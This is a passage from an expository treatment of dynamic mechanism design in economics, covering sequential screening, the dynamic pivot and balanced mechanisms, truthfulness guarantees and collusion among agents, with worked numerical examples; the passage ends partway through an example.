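Suppose an agent's type has two parts, a and b. If the agent knows both when it reports, truthful reporting must be at least as good as reporting any false pair, whatever the true pair is. If it reports a before learning b, reporting a truthfully only has to be best on average over the values b might take. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design: An elementary introduction*, states the two requirements for a two-period problem. Truthful reporting must be best in the first period on average over the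 type still to come, and best in the second period once the agent knows that type. Payments that make truthful reporting best when the agent knows both parts also do so when it learns them in sequence, because a report that is best for each b is best on average. The reverse doesn't hold, so some decision rules become possible only when the agent learns its type gradually.

*Efficient sequential screening with informational externalities* (Zik, 2022) considers a government that may sell a plant to a private firm, which would then be a monopolist. The firm's marginal cost affects its profit and the price consumers pay, while its fixed cost affects only its profit. Suppose consumers gain 4 if the firm's marginal cost is low and 1 if it is high. The fixed cost is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 8, and the plant is worth 10 to society if the government keeps it.

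| Fixed cost | Profit, low marginal cost | Welfare if sold | Profit, high marginal cost | Welfare if sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The government should sell the plant only when welfare exceeds 10, which means selling to a firm with low marginal cost and a fixed cost of 2 or 5. If the firm already knows both costs, it will report whichever pair brings the lowest price, so there can be only one price. No single price works, because one low enough for the firm with a profit of 7, which should get the plant, also attracts the firm with a profit of 8, which should not.

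Now suppose the government makes its offer when the firm knows its marginal cost but has not yet tested its fixed cost. For a fee of 1.2, the firm gets the right to buy the plant later at a price of 6. A firm with low marginal cost would use that right in two of the three cases, gaining 4 in one and 1 in the other, an average of 1.67 over all three, so it pays the fee. A firm with high marginal cost would use it in only one case and gain 2, an average of 0.67, so it declines. After paying, the firm with low marginal cost buys exactly when its profit exceeds 6, which is when it should.

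The same offer fails if the firm has already seen its fixed cost. The plant then costs 7.2 in total, so the firm with high marginal cost and a profit of 8 accepts, and the firm with low marginal cost and a profit of 7 refuses. The early offer works because a firm with high marginal cost must decide whether to lie before it sees its fixed cost, so it cannot lie only in the one case where lying is profitable.

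Learning in pieces helps only if the pieces arrive in the right order. Suppose the firm learns its fixed cost first. To sell only when the marginal cost turns out low, the government must charge at least 8 if the fixed cost is 2, but no more than 7 if it is 5. A firm with a fixed cost of 2 would use the lower price more often and gain more from it, so no fee that a firm with a fixed cost of 5 is willing to pay can stop it from claiming a fixed cost of 5. Zik gives the general condition for a buyer who learns two things in turn, both of which raise the item's value to her. Payments can make her report truthfully under a selling rule if and only if the lowest value at which she gets the item never rises as her first piece of news improves. If she learns both things at once, that lowest value must be the same whatever the first piece of news is. When the welfare-maximising rule requires the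 lowest value to rise, Zik proves that the planner can do no better than a single price, as if the buyer had learned both things at once.

A planner who cares about revenue can gain in a related way. An agent with private information can usually keep part of the benefit from it, because the planner has to leave the agent something in return for the truth. *Dynamic contracting* (Eső and Szentes, 2017) shows in a general model that the planner need not leave the agent anything for information the agent acquires after signing the contract. Suppose Ben does not yet know whether his second period at R is worth 7.5 or 0.5. The planner can promise him the site in that period at a price of 1, which is Ana's loss. He will take it when his value is 7.5 and keep 6.5, so the promise is worth 3.25 to him on average, and the planner can charge him up to 3.25 for it in advance. If he had known his value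 when he signed, he would have refused that fee whenever the value was 0.5. For this to work, Ben must be bound by the contract, since half the time he pays the fee and gets nothing.

The two kinds of result are consistent because they change different things. Athey and Segal hold fixed what the buyer knows about herself and let her see a decision that reveals the seller's type before she reports, which gives her more ways to lie and makes truthfulness harder to achieve. Pavan, Segal and Toikka hold fixed the type that an agent ends up with and let the agent learn it in pieces instead of all at once. This removes some of the possible lies, so truthfulness becomes easier. The buyer in the trading example has only one number to report, so she can't be asked for it in pieces, and the firm in Zik's example has no other agent to learn about.

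With several agents and several rounds, both effects are usually present. Pavan, Segal and Toikka's model assumes that each agent sees only its own type and the decisions that concern it, but the buyer could discover θ1 from that information alone. Zik sketches an extension to several buyers that removes this danger by requiring the rule to satisfy his condition for each buyer separately, for every combination of signals that the others might have received.

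## How strong a guarantee can survive repeated reports?

Strategyproofness requires honest reporting to be an agent's best choice whatever the others do. When everyone reports once, simultaneously, the others can only choose what to report. When agents report repeatedly, the others can also base their later reports on what an agent said or received earlier, and few mechanisms keep honesty best against every such plan.

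### Two auctions in a row

A planner sells two identical items one after the other, each in a second-price auction. Bidder 1 values each item at 4. Bidder 2 bids 3 for the first item. For the second she bids 0 if bidder 1 bid 0 for the first, and 10 otherwise.

| Bidder 1's first bid | First item | Second item | Bidder 1's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | wins, pays 3 | loses to a bid of 10 | 1 |
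| 0 | loses | wins, pays 0 | 4 |

Each auction is strategyproof on its own, but the two together are not, because under bidder 2's plan the first bid can change the price of the second item.

Secret bids protected Jane's auction, but they don't help here. Bidder 2 wins the first item only if bidder 1 bids less than 3, so she could plan to bid 0 after winning and 10 after losing. Bidder 1 would then face the same choice. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Supplement to “Dynamic Mechanism Design”*, give this as the reason honesty is not a dominant strategy in one of their mechanisms. To remove the problem, the planner would have to withhold the first result until it had both sets of bids.

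Visible bids could make buyer 1 lie in Jane's auction, and they cause the same problem when a single item is sold to bidders who bid in turn. In *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022) describe a first bidder with a value of 10 who should bid 11, because the others plan to bid 9 if he bids exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding* (2008) shows that only the last bidder in such an auction has a dominant strategy.

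Dobzinski and colleagues call plans like these unreasonable. Bidder 2's plan is risky if she values each item at 3, since she might pay 4 for the second. But if she knows bidder 1's value, she can threaten to bid 3.99 instead of 10 at no cost, because he will still outbid her. He then gains 1.01 if he is honest, and 4 if he bids 0 first and lets her have the first item free. If both bid honestly throughout, he gains 2 and she gains nothing, so both prefer the dishonest arrangement. It reduces the planner's revenue from 6 to 0 and welfare from 8 to 7.

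### What an agent may know

The usual weaker guarantees all assume that the other agents report honestly. They differ in how much an agent could know and still have no reason to lie. Let G be the agent's total reward from now on, minus its payments, and let K be what it knows when it reports. Honesty is best given K if

E[G under honest reporting | K] ≥ E[G under any other reporting plan | K].

| Guarantee | What the others do | What K may contain |
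|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | anything, including plans that react to the agent | everything |
| Ex post truthful | report honestly | everyone's types in every period, including future ones |
| Periodic ex post truthful | report honestly | everyone's types up to now |
| Bayesian truthful | report honestly | the agent's own types and what it has learned about the others |

Each guarantee implies the ones below it, because assuming that the others are honest rules out some of their plans, and an inequality that holds in every case also holds on average.

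The two auctions are *ex post truthful*. If bidder 2 always bids her true value, bidder 1's first bid does not affect the second auction, so he would bid honestly in each even if he knew all her values in advance. Pavan and colleagues prove the same guarantee for every report after the first in a wider class of mechanisms, where each of those reports affects only the current decision and no decision affects later rewards or types. For the first report, they prove only that honesty is best on average over the types still to come.

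In a one-time decision, where agents know their own rewards and report simultaneously, ex post truthfulness and strategyproofness coincide. If honesty is best against every type the others might truthfully report, it is also best against every report they might make, because the planner responds to a report the same way whether it is true or false. A planner could therefore turn an ex post truthful mechanism into a strategyproof one by having all agents report everything at once.

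Strategyproofness can require a great deal of communication. Dobzinski and colleagues consider two bidders for m identical items, where each extra item is worth less to a bidder than the one before. An ex post truthful mechanism can find the best division using a number of bits that grows only as a power of log m. A strategyproof mechanism that finds it needs at least on the order of m log m bits if everyone can see all the messages and a bidder who gets nothing pays nothing. When types arrive over time, a mechanism cannot even ask for all of them at once.

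Bergemann and Välimäki use a standard called *periodic ex post truthfulness*, and the next section presents payments that meet it. The agent may know the whole history and the others' current types, but has to rely on probabilities for what comes later. Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues (2010) call their version "within-period ex post" in *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms*. They point out that it is equivalent to strategyproofness in the final period, since nobody can react afterwards. In earlier periods, an agent still relies on the others' future honesty, as the café's morning customer relied on the noon customers.

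*Bayesian truthfulness* also depends on what agents don't yet know. In Athey and Segal's trading example, the buyer had no reason to lie under the average-cost charge until the first trade revealed the seller's type. With repeated reports, a planner therefore has to check the guarantee at every history, given what the agent knows at that point. Payments that keep all the money among the agents often guarantee only Bayesian truthfulness, a weaker standard that makes them more fragile. A planner may also accept approximate honesty, where an agent can gain only a little by lying, as a later section discusses.

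### Why the guarantee is only periodic

The guarantee is called "periodic" because it covers only what an agent could know when she reports. Bergemann and Välimäki explain that she may later learn something that makes her regret the planner's decision, and therefore her report.

Suppose the choice of site is final, and Ben will learn only after the first period whether a second period at R is worth 7.5 or 0.5 to him, with equal chances. He reports an expected total value of 5 for R, the planner chooses R, and he pays Ana's loss of 2, so he expects to net 3. If the second period turns out to be worth 0.5, his total value for R is 1.5, which is less than the 2 he paid. He would have done better to claim that R was worth less than 2, but he could not have known that when he reported.

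If Ben's chance of good news could be anything between 0 and 1, no payments can spare him this regret while the planner still chooses the site with the higher expected welfare. The planner has to charge him 2 more for R than for L so that he wants R exactly when it is worth more than 2 to him on average. It can't refund part of that after bad news, because the site is already fixed by then and Ben would claim bad news whatever he had learned. Full ex post truthfulness is therefore impossible here, even though Ana has no private news.

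### Checking one lie at a time

Proving that honesty is best over many periods seems to require comparing it with every possible reporting plan. An agent whose type takes one of two values in each of ten periods has 2,046 possible type histories at which it must report, and therefore 2^2046 plans.

The *one-shot deviation principle* reduces the task to checking that, at every history, the agent can't gain by lying once and reporting honestly from then on. The ten-period example has about 700,000 such cases, one for each combination of true types and earlier reports.

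To see why this is enough, suppose that some plan with several lies did better than honesty. Only honest reports follow the plan's last lie, so the check applies, and replacing that lie with the truth doesn't make the agent worse off. Repeating this step removes every lie, still without making the agent worse off, so the plan can't have been better than honesty.

A plan that runs forever may have no last lie. Pavan and colleagues handle this with discounting. Suppose a plan gains ε > 0 over honesty. If rewards and payments are suitably bounded, discounting makes distant periods matter so little that the agent loses at most ε/2 by returning to honesty at some late period T. The modified plan still gains at least ε/2 with only finitely many lies, which the previous argument rules out.

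Bergemann and Välimäki use the principle to prove that their payments work. They assume that the agent will be honest from the next period on, so they only have to show that the agent doesn't gain by lying in the current period.

### Honesty after one's own lie

The proof requires the check to hold at every history, including those that follow the agent's own earlier lies, because an agent who has lied may want to lie again even if it would have wanted to stay honest after an honest history.

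Pavan and colleagues give a general example of this, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose an agent learns a in the first period and b in the second, each equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, and an item is worth a × b to it. The planner asks for each number as the agent learns it. If both reports are 0.8, the agent buys the item for 0.5, and otherwise it gets nothing and pays nothing. An agent whose numbers are both 0.8 gains 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.14 by buying the item. To any other agent the item is worth at most 0.4, which is less than the price, so an agent that has been honest so far has no reason to lie.

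But an agent whose a is 0.5 might have claimed 0.8. If b then turns out to be 0.8, an honest second report would commit the agent to paying 0.5 for an item worth 0.4, so it lies again and reports 0.5. This has done no harm so far, since the agent ends up with nothing, as it would have if it had been honest.

Now suppose the planner also pays 0.03 to anyone who reports 0.8 in the first period. If an agent with a true a of 0.5 lies about a and is then honest about b, it collects 0.03 but loses 0.1 half the time, so it loses 0.02 on average. If it instead lies about a and then reports 0.5 for b whatever b is, it earns 0.03 for certain. A planner who checks only single lies told after honest reports would miss this and conclude that honesty is best.

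The planner can't work out the item's value to the agent from b alone. A setting is *Markov* if an agent's current type contains everything about its past that matters for its future rewards and types. The example becomes Markov if the planner asks in the second period for the item's value, a × b, instead of b. An agent with a value of 0.4 then reports 0.4 and doesn't buy, whatever it said about a. Lying about a to get the 0.03 now benefits the agent even if it is honest afterwards, so checking single lies reveals the flaw.

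In a Markov setting, an agent who lied yesterday faces the same future as one who made the same report honestly and has the same type today. The same reports bring both agents the same decisions and payments, which they value equally, so if honesty is best for the honest agent, it is also best for the liar. Sometimes no honest agent could have today's type after yesterday's report. The planner can then give the liar whichever treatment it prefers among those available to possible types, so that it too has no reason to lie. Pavan, Segal and Toikka restrict part of their main paper to Markov settings because agents there can be honest even after they have lied, and checking single lies suffices.

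A planner can make other settings Markov by having agents report their entire type history every period, an idea Pavan and colleagues credit to Robert Townsend. An agent who lied earlier then has a chance to correct the record, but each report has many parts, which creates more ways to lie. Sometimes a summary of the history is enough, so a bidder who learns an item's value from repeated noisy trials can report its current estimate instead of every result.

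### Letting the planner play the agents' strategies

For one-time decisions, the revelation principle allows a planner to consider only mechanisms in which agents report their types honestly. Bergemann and Välimäki cite Roger Myerson's 1986 extension to information that arrives over time. Given any mechanism and the strategies that agents follow in equilibrium, the planner can instead ask each agent in every period for its new information, work out the message the agent would have sent under its strategy, and take the resulting decision. Lying to this planner has the same effect as deviating from that strategy, which doesn't benefit the agent in equilibrium.

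The new mechanism's guarantee is only as strong as that of the equilibrium it copies. If the original strategies were best only on average, so is honest reporting. The guarantee also covers only agents who have reported honestly so far, and some definitions include this limit. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), for example, agents both report to the planner and act on its recommendations. The definition requires them to follow a recommendation only after a truthful report. After a false one, they may do whatever serves them best.

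Hidden actions complicate the principle further, because an agent's past actions can affect what it knows and wants now. Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, proves a version in which agents report their whole private history, including their actions. The proof assumes that the probabilities of later events, given what an agent knows, are the same in the original mechanism and its honest copy. Tian also cites a result by Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky that the principle can fail or hold in finite games, depending on which beliefs the equilibrium concept lets players hold after unexpected events. Tian's definition requires only that honest reporting be an equilibrium, so there may be others with different outcomes. For example, the arrangement in which two bidders shared out the items exists alongside the honest equilibrium.

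The revelation principle also depends on the planner's commitment to its rules. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) explains that the principle fails when a planner can commit only to short-term contracts, because the planner can use an honest report against the agent in the next contract. The paper proves a replacement in which the agent reports to a communication device and the planner observes the device's output.

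### How much agents should see

A planner that runs the agents' strategies for them must also decide what to tell them along the way. Agents who see less are easier to keep honest, so a planner that wants only Bayesian truthfulness should tell each agent as little as possible. That minimum is usually the decision that concerns the agent, which Pavan, Segal and Toikka assume no mechanism can conceal. They let the planner hide even the agents' payments.

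Under periodic ex post truthfulness, the planner can publish all past reports and decisions, as Bergemann and Välimäki's mechanism does, because honesty is best whatever the others' current types are. Publishing them still has a drawback if some agents may be dishonest, since it gives those agents more to react to.

Repeating a mechanism also makes secrecy harder to maintain. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2026) study a planner who has private information and uses the same mechanism repeatedly. In their example, demand is equally likely to be low or high, and only the seller knows which. The buyer values the good at 1 with probability 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high, and at 1/2 otherwise. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high.

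A buyer who values the good at 1/2 thinks demand is high with probability 1/3, so she expects to pay 1/2. A buyer who values it at 1 thinks demand is high with probability 2/3, so she expects to pay 1. Both types are just willing to trade, and the seller collects 0.75 on average, which is the buyer's full expected value.

If demand stays the same and the buyer returns, she learns from the first price whether demand is low or high. When it is low, she keeps collecting free goods, and when it is high, she pays 3/2 once and never comes back. Doval and Smolin prove that over the long run, if the buyer's value doesn't depend on the seller's information, the seller can do no better than if the buyer knew that information from the start. The best prices are then 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earn 1/2 and 2/3, an average of about 0.58.

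In this example the buyer's report never affects the price, so she has no reason to lie about her value, but she stops being willing to trade. The same learning also undermines honesty whenever honesty depends on an agent not knowing something that stays fixed. Eventually honesty has to be best for every possible value of the hidden variable, which is close to an ex post requirement.

Doval and Smolin also ask whether a planner could do better with rules that depend on the whole history of reports. Such rules conceal no more than a fixed mechanism does, but they let the planner compare how often an agent reports each type with how often that type should occur, and punish agents whose reports don't match. If the planner can use payments, however, these rules bring about no decisions that a fixed mechanism couldn't.

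## Which payments keep agents truthful at every step?

One way to align the agents' interests is to make each agent care about the total reward of all agents. In each period the agents report their current types, and the planner takes the action that maximises expected social welfare from then on. It then pays each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards in that period, as calculated from those agents' reports. Athey and Segal call this the *team mechanism*, and Cavallo and colleagues propose the same payments for planners such as their taxi dispatcher.

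If the others are honest, an agent's own reward plus its payment equals the period's social welfare. The agent and the planner therefore both want to maximize social welfare from now on, so a lie cannot lead the planner to an action that is better for either of them. This is true whatever the others' current types are and whatever anyone reported before, so the mechanism is periodic ex post truthful.

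When the choice of site is final, the planner opens at R and pays Ana 1 in the first period and 4 in the second. If she lied to get L, she would get a value of 2 and no payments. But the payments total 5, which equals the social welfare, and with n agents they total n − 1 times the social welfare.

Cavallo and colleagues recover the money with a fixed charge. Before the first report, the planner calculates what the other agents can expect to earn, then collects that amount from the agent in instalments. No report can change the charge, so truthful reporting is still best, and the planner breaks even on average. But an agent may later regret joining. In their example, one agent earns 0.4 per period, and another earns either 0 in every period or 1 in every period, with equal probability. The first agent receives the second's reward and pays a fixed 0.5 per period. If the second agent's reward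 turns out to be 0, the first is left with 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 per period and would like to leave.

### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Bergemann and Välimäki found payments that keep agents honest and willing to stay after every history. In each period, an agent pays for the harm the current decision does to the others, now and later.

Let s be the current situation, meaning the state of the MDP and all the agents' current types, and let γ be the discount factor. Write W(s) for the highest social welfare the planner can expect from now on, and Q(s) for the highest total the other agents could expect if this agent were absent. The agent's *marginal contribution* is the difference:

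M(s) = W(s) − Q(s).

The planner wants the agent to end up with exactly this amount, whenever one starts counting. It therefore gives the agent a slice in each period, the *flow marginal contribution*, where s′ is the next situation:

m(s) = M(s) − γE[M(s′)].

From any period on, the discounted slices add up to M. Let a be the action the planner takes and b the action it would take without the agent. Write v for the agent's reward today and q for the others' total reward today. The charge that leaves the agent with m(s) is v(a) − m(s), which works out as

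p = [q(b) − q(a)] + γ(E[Q(s′) | b] − E[Q(s′) | a]).

The term in square brackets is what the other agents lose today, and the rest is what they lose from tomorrow on because the planner chose a instead of b.

To prove that honesty is best, suppose the others are honest and the agent will be honest from the next period on, so that it can expect M(s′) from then. Let c be the action that follows its report today, true or false. Its total is

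v(c) − p + γE[M(s′) | c].

The charge for c is q(b) − q(c) + γ(E[Q(s′) | b] − E[Q(s′) | c]). Putting this in, and writing M as W − Q, gives

v(c) + q(c) − q(b) − γE[Q(s′) | b] + γE[Q(s′) | c] + γE[W(s′) | c] − γE[Q(s′) | c].

The two terms in E[Q(s′) | c] cancel. The terms with b add up to Q(s), since b is the best action for the others alone. That leaves

v(c) + q(c) + γE[W(s′) | c] − Q(s).

The agent's report has no effect on Q(s). The other three terms add up to the social welfare from taking c today and the best actions afterwards, and a is the action that maximizes this welfare. The planner chooses a when the agent reports honestly, so the agent can't gain by lying, and honesty gives it W(s) − Q(s). The one-shot deviation principle extends this result to plans that involve more than one lie.

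If Ana claims 6 for L, she now pays 1 for the reward Ben loses today and 4 for the reward he loses tomorrow. The planner collects all 5 at once, so an agent can no longer lower its payment by steering the process into a state where the others have little left to lose. The charge stays at 5 even if Ben learns only later whether his second period is worth 7.5 or 0.5, because it depends only on his expected loss.

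Sometimes an agent has to pay for a delay. In the earlier example, one bidder values a single item at 0.5, and a second bidder will learn next period whether it is worth 1 or 0 to her. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner does better to wait. Getting the item next period instead of today is worth 0.45 to the first bidder rather than 0.5, so the second bidder pays the 0.05 difference. If the item then proves to be worth 1 to her, she buys it for 0.5. Let x be her chance of good news. Waiting gives her 0.45x − 0.05, which is positive when x is above 1/9, and waiting raises social welfare for the same values of x. She therefore has no reason to misstate her chances.

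### The price of making others wait

In the facility that completes one task per period, these charges can fall far below ordinary auction prices. If the tasks of agents A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 4, again with a discount factor of 0.9, the planner serves them in that order. Without A, B and C would together get 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6. With A served first, they each wait one period longer and together get 0.9 × 9.6 = 8.64. A therefore pays the difference, 0.96, and B pays 0.4 when its turn comes.

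In a single auction for the first slot, A would pay B's value, 6. In the formula, the others lose that 6 today, but A gets 5.04 of it back because B and C still have their tasks to complete tomorrow.

| A's place in the queue | A's net gain at the pivot price | A's net gain if each slot costs the next-highest value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 − 0.96 = 9.04 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Second | 0.9 × (10 − 0.4) = 8.64 | 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4 |
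| Third | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |

At auction prices A would again understate its value, but at the pivot price it wants to go first, which maximizes welfare. B could go first only by outbidding A and paying 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 4) = 1.36. This would leave B with 4.64, less than the 5.04 it gets by waiting its turn.

Bergemann and Välimäki apply the same rule to a licence that a planner reassigns every period, where a bidder learns what the licence is worth to her only while she holds it. The others learn nothing while they wait, so each period the winner again pays a tenth of what they could have earned in total without her. Suppose one rival values the licence at 0.5 per period and the other at either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Without the winner, the planner would give the licence to the uncertain rival for one period, then to whichever rival valued it more. That is worth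 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) = 7.25 in total, so the winner pays 0.725 per period, more than the 0.5 that either rival expects from the licence today.

The winner need not be the bidder with the highest expected value today, either. If the uncertain bidder's only rival values the licence at 0.8, she should get it first. She pays 0.8 for something worth 0.5 to her on average, because she may discover she wants to keep it.

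Finding the best policy usually becomes intractable with many agents, since the number of joint states grows exponentially. Licences like this are an exception, because the planner can compute a number called the Gittins index for each bidder from that bidder's information alone, and give the licence to the bidder with the highest index. Cavallo and colleagues use this to run their version of the mechanism in time proportional to the number of agents.

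### Could the planner charge anything else?

The planner could collect the same charges later, with interest, without changing any agent's incentives. Bergemann and Välimäki rule this out with a condition they call *efficient exit*, under which an agent that can no longer affect any present or future decision neither pays nor receives anything. They also assume that agents' preferences can vary widely. Each agent's possible types include one that gets nothing from any decision from now on and, for every decision and every amount x, one that gets x from that decision today and nothing afterwards.

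Under these conditions they prove that the dynamic pivot payments are the only ones that are periodic ex post truthful, lead to welfare-maximising decisions and never give an agent a reason to leave. The proof relies mainly on the short-lived types. Suppose a decision harms the others by 5 and the planner charges 4 for it. A type that values the decision at 4.5 would lie to get it, although the harm exceeds the benefit. If the planner charges 6, a type that values it at 5.5 should get it but would rather leave.

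Dropping the participation and exit requirements allows slightly more choice of payments. Yoon proves that when rewards and transition probabilities stay the same over time and any type is possible, every periodic ex post truthful mechanism that maximises welfare belongs to one family. In this family, each agent's total expected payment is an amount that its own report can't affect, minus the others' expected return. That amount is zero in the team mechanism and Q(s) in the dynamic pivot mechanism.

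The pivot charges are never negative as long as the others could take the same decisions without the agent. This condition fails in a trade, which needs both a buyer and a seller, and the planner pays the seller more than it collects from the buyer. Yoon asks whether entry fees can cover this deficit. Suppose a seller and a buyer can trade one item in each of two periods, and each draws a new value for it every period, uniformly between 0 and 1. The planner's deficit equals the gain from trade, which averages 1/6 per period, so a fee of 1/6 from each agent at the start covers both periods on average. Even a seller who values the first item at 1, and so expects no sale, will pay the fee, because she expects to gain 1/6 in the second period. If values never change, she knows that she won't sell in the second period either, and refuses any fee. Over an unlimited horizon, Yoon shows that fees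 can cover the deficit if the agents are patient enough and their values eventually become independent of their initial values.

### Keeping the money among the agents

Entry fees balance the planner's budget only on average, whereas Athey and Segal's *balanced mechanism* balances it exactly in every period. Each agent receives an incentive payment equal to the change that its latest report makes to the others' expected returns, given everyone's reports up to the previous period. The other agents fund the payment in equal shares.

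In the earlier example, the facility can move after the first period, when Ben learns whether R is now worth 7.5 or 0.5 to him, with equal chances. Ana gets 1 from L and nothing from R, so she expects 0.5 before Ben reports. If he reports 7.5, the facility goes to R, her expected return falls by 0.5, and he pays her 0.5. If he reports 0.5, it goes to L, her expected return rises by 0.5, and she pays him 0.5. Ben therefore pays 1 more when he reports 7.5 than when he reports 0.5. This difference equals L's value to Ana, so he wants R only if it is worth more than 1 to him.

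Ana could also try to profit from Ben's payments. If she claims that L is worth 3 to her, Ben will either pay her 1.5 or receive 1.5 from her. These payments still average zero as long as Ben is honest, so exaggerating gains her nothing. The general proof also uses the fact that an honest report changes a correct forecast by zero on average. An agent's share of the others' incentive payments therefore averages zero, whatever it has reported itself. Its own incentive payments sum over time to the others' total return minus a constant, so it has the same incentives as in the team mechanism.

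This also solves the trading example, where every way of charging the buyer gave either her or the seller a reason to lie. With θ2 evenly spread between 0 and 2, the buyer pays θ1(r² − 4/3)/2 when she reports r. She faces the seller's actual cost, so she reports truthfully. The seller receives her payment, which averages zero whatever θ1 it reports, so it gains nothing by misreporting.

The truthfulness guarantee is only Bayesian, and an agent may do worse in the mechanism than it would by leaving. Athey and Segal show that sufficiently patient agents can still sustain the mechanism without an outside enforcer. They assume a finite number of types and actions, a type process that settles into one long-run distribution, and positive average welfare under that distribution. A single report then has only a passing effect on the future, so the payments stay bounded however patient the agents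 are. The value of continued cooperation grows without bound as agents become more patient, so the threat of ending cooperation is enough to make everyone pay.

### What the payments take for granted

All these payments require *private values*, meaning that an agent's reward depends on its own type and the decisions, but not on what other agents know. *Efficient Dynamic Mechanisms in Environments with Interdependent Valuations* (Liu, 2014) gives an example in which two oil firms want the same drilling licence. Firm 1 has tested the area and knows whether it holds 4 or 6 units of oil.

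| Oil in the area | Worth to firm 1 | Worth to firm 2 | Best owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | Firm 1 |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | Firm 2 |

Firm 1 should get the licence when it is worth 7 to it and not when it is worth 11. No price can achieve this, because a price low enough for firm 1 to buy at 7 is also low enough at 11. The team payment fails too. If firm 1 reports 6 units when there are 4, the licence goes to firm 2, and the planner pays firm 1 the 12 that firm 2 would earn if the report were true, which is more than the 7 firm 1 would get by reporting truthfully.

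Liu solves this with a later auction. Firm 2 tests a neighbouring area, which holds the same amount of oil as the first with probability 3/4. The planner promises firm 1 that if it gives up the first licence, it will receive 4 if firm 2 then reports 4 units, and 16 if firm 2 reports 6. When the first area holds 4 units, this promise is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 7 on average, and firm 1 does no worse by keeping the licence. When it holds 6, the promise is worth 13 and the licence only 11. Firm 2's honest report serves as a check on firm 1's earlier one. This method requires agents' types to be correlated over time, and if there is a last period, no later report can check the reports made in it. Firm 2's report in the second auction needs no such check, because extra oil raises firm 2's value faster than firm 1's, and a price of 11 makes firm 2 report honestly. Liu gives conditions of this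 kind under which truthful payments exist even when types are independent.

*Independent types* are the opposite requirement, that one agent's private information reveal nothing about another's, given the planner's decisions. The dynamic pivot and balanced mechanisms need this, but the team mechanism does not. Suppose Ana hears privately whether Ben's second period at R will be worth 7.5 or 0.5. If the planner asks her, she will always answer 0.5, since that cuts her price for L from 5 to 1.5. Under the team mechanism she would answer truthfully, because the planner pays her Ben's actual rewards.

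The balanced mechanism is also sensitive to mistakes in the planner's forecast. Suppose the planner thinks Ben's chance of 7.5 is one half, but Ana knows that it is 0.8. Ben's payments to her then no longer average zero. On average, she gains 0.3 from them if she is honest and 2.1 if she claims that L is worth 7 to her, and the false claim changes no decision. In the dynamic pivot mechanism, Ben would pay 1 for R whatever his chances had been. In the team mechanism, agents can report their own reward functions and probabilities at the start as part of their types, and they have no reason to lie about them. Athey and Segal note that if agents disagree about the probabilities, the planner can no longer choose a single best policy without taking sides.

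The payments also rely on everyone discounting at the same rate. If Ana gives the second period less than a quarter of the weight she gives the first, the team payments of 1 and 4 are worth less than 2 to her, and she will lie to get L. The pivot charge avoids this problem because she would pay all 5 at once. But the uncertain bidder pays 0.8 for a licence worth 0.5 on average today because of what she may gain in later periods. If she cares much less about those periods than the planner assumes, she will claim there is no chance that she will value the licence.

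### When three or more agents share the bill

Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, argues that with three or more agents, honesty in the balanced mechanism is fragile even when all the mechanism's assumptions hold. In his example, a planner chooses yes or no after two rounds. If the planner chooses no, everyone gets 0. If the planner chooses yes, Green gets −6, and Blue and Red each get 4 if their own final type is high and 1 if it is low, so the planner should choose yes only if both types are high. In each round, Blue and Red each report their current chance of ending up high, which starts at one half.

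Suppose Red and Blue both falsely report 0 in the first round. A yes would cost the other two agents 2 in total, and Blue's report appears to prevent it, so Blue receives 0.5, half from Red and half from Green. Red receives the same. In the second round, both report that they are high, and the planner says yes. Neither agent pays, because the planner values each report against the other's last one, which was 0, so neither report appears to harm anyone.

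| Average result with three agents | Blue | Red | Green | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both report 0, then high | 2.75 | 2.75 | −6.5 | −1 |

Honesty is still an equilibrium, since neither of them gains by lying alone. But after Red has reported 0, Blue loses nothing by claiming to be high. If Red's 0 was true, the answer will be no anyway, and if it was false, Blue may get a yes without paying. Honesty is therefore *weakly dominated*, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. In a more elaborate version, Csóka shows that repeatedly deleting such strategies removes every efficient way of playing. The problem did not arise in the trading example because, with only two agents, each would fund the other's payment in full and they would gain nothing by lying together.

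Under the replacement, the planner processes each round's reports one at a time, valuing each given those already processed, and agents pay each other directly. Anyone who gains from a report pays the reporter the amount of the gain, and the reporter pays anyone who loses the amount of the loss. Suppose Blue and Red try the same manipulation, with Blue's reports processed first. In the first round, Blue's report makes a yes look impossible, so Green gains 1.5 and pays Blue that amount. In the second, Red's report changes the answer to yes, so Red pays Green 6. Green ends up with −6 − 1.5 + 6 = −1.5, the same as when everyone is honest, while Blue and Red's combined average falls from 2 to 0.5.

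### Guaranteed returns

The new payments guarantee every honest agent a fixed minimum expected return, whatever the others do, and these minimums add up to the highest possible social welfare. Csóka and his coauthors now call this a *guaranteed-utility equilibrium*. It differs from strategyproofness because an agent may still earn more by lying against a particular dishonest opponent. But when the others are honest, they get at least their minimums, which leaves the agent at most its own minimum. For the same reason, a group of agents can't raise its total return by colluding against honest outsiders.

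*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) illustrates this with a one-time decision. Three agents each value a project at −6 or 10 with equal probability, and the planner goes ahead if at least two report 10. On average the project adds 9 to social welfare, or 3 per agent. For a one-time decision, the balanced mechanism uses the expected-externality payment, with the other agents paying equal shares. The last column gives the new payments, averaged over all orders of processing the reports.

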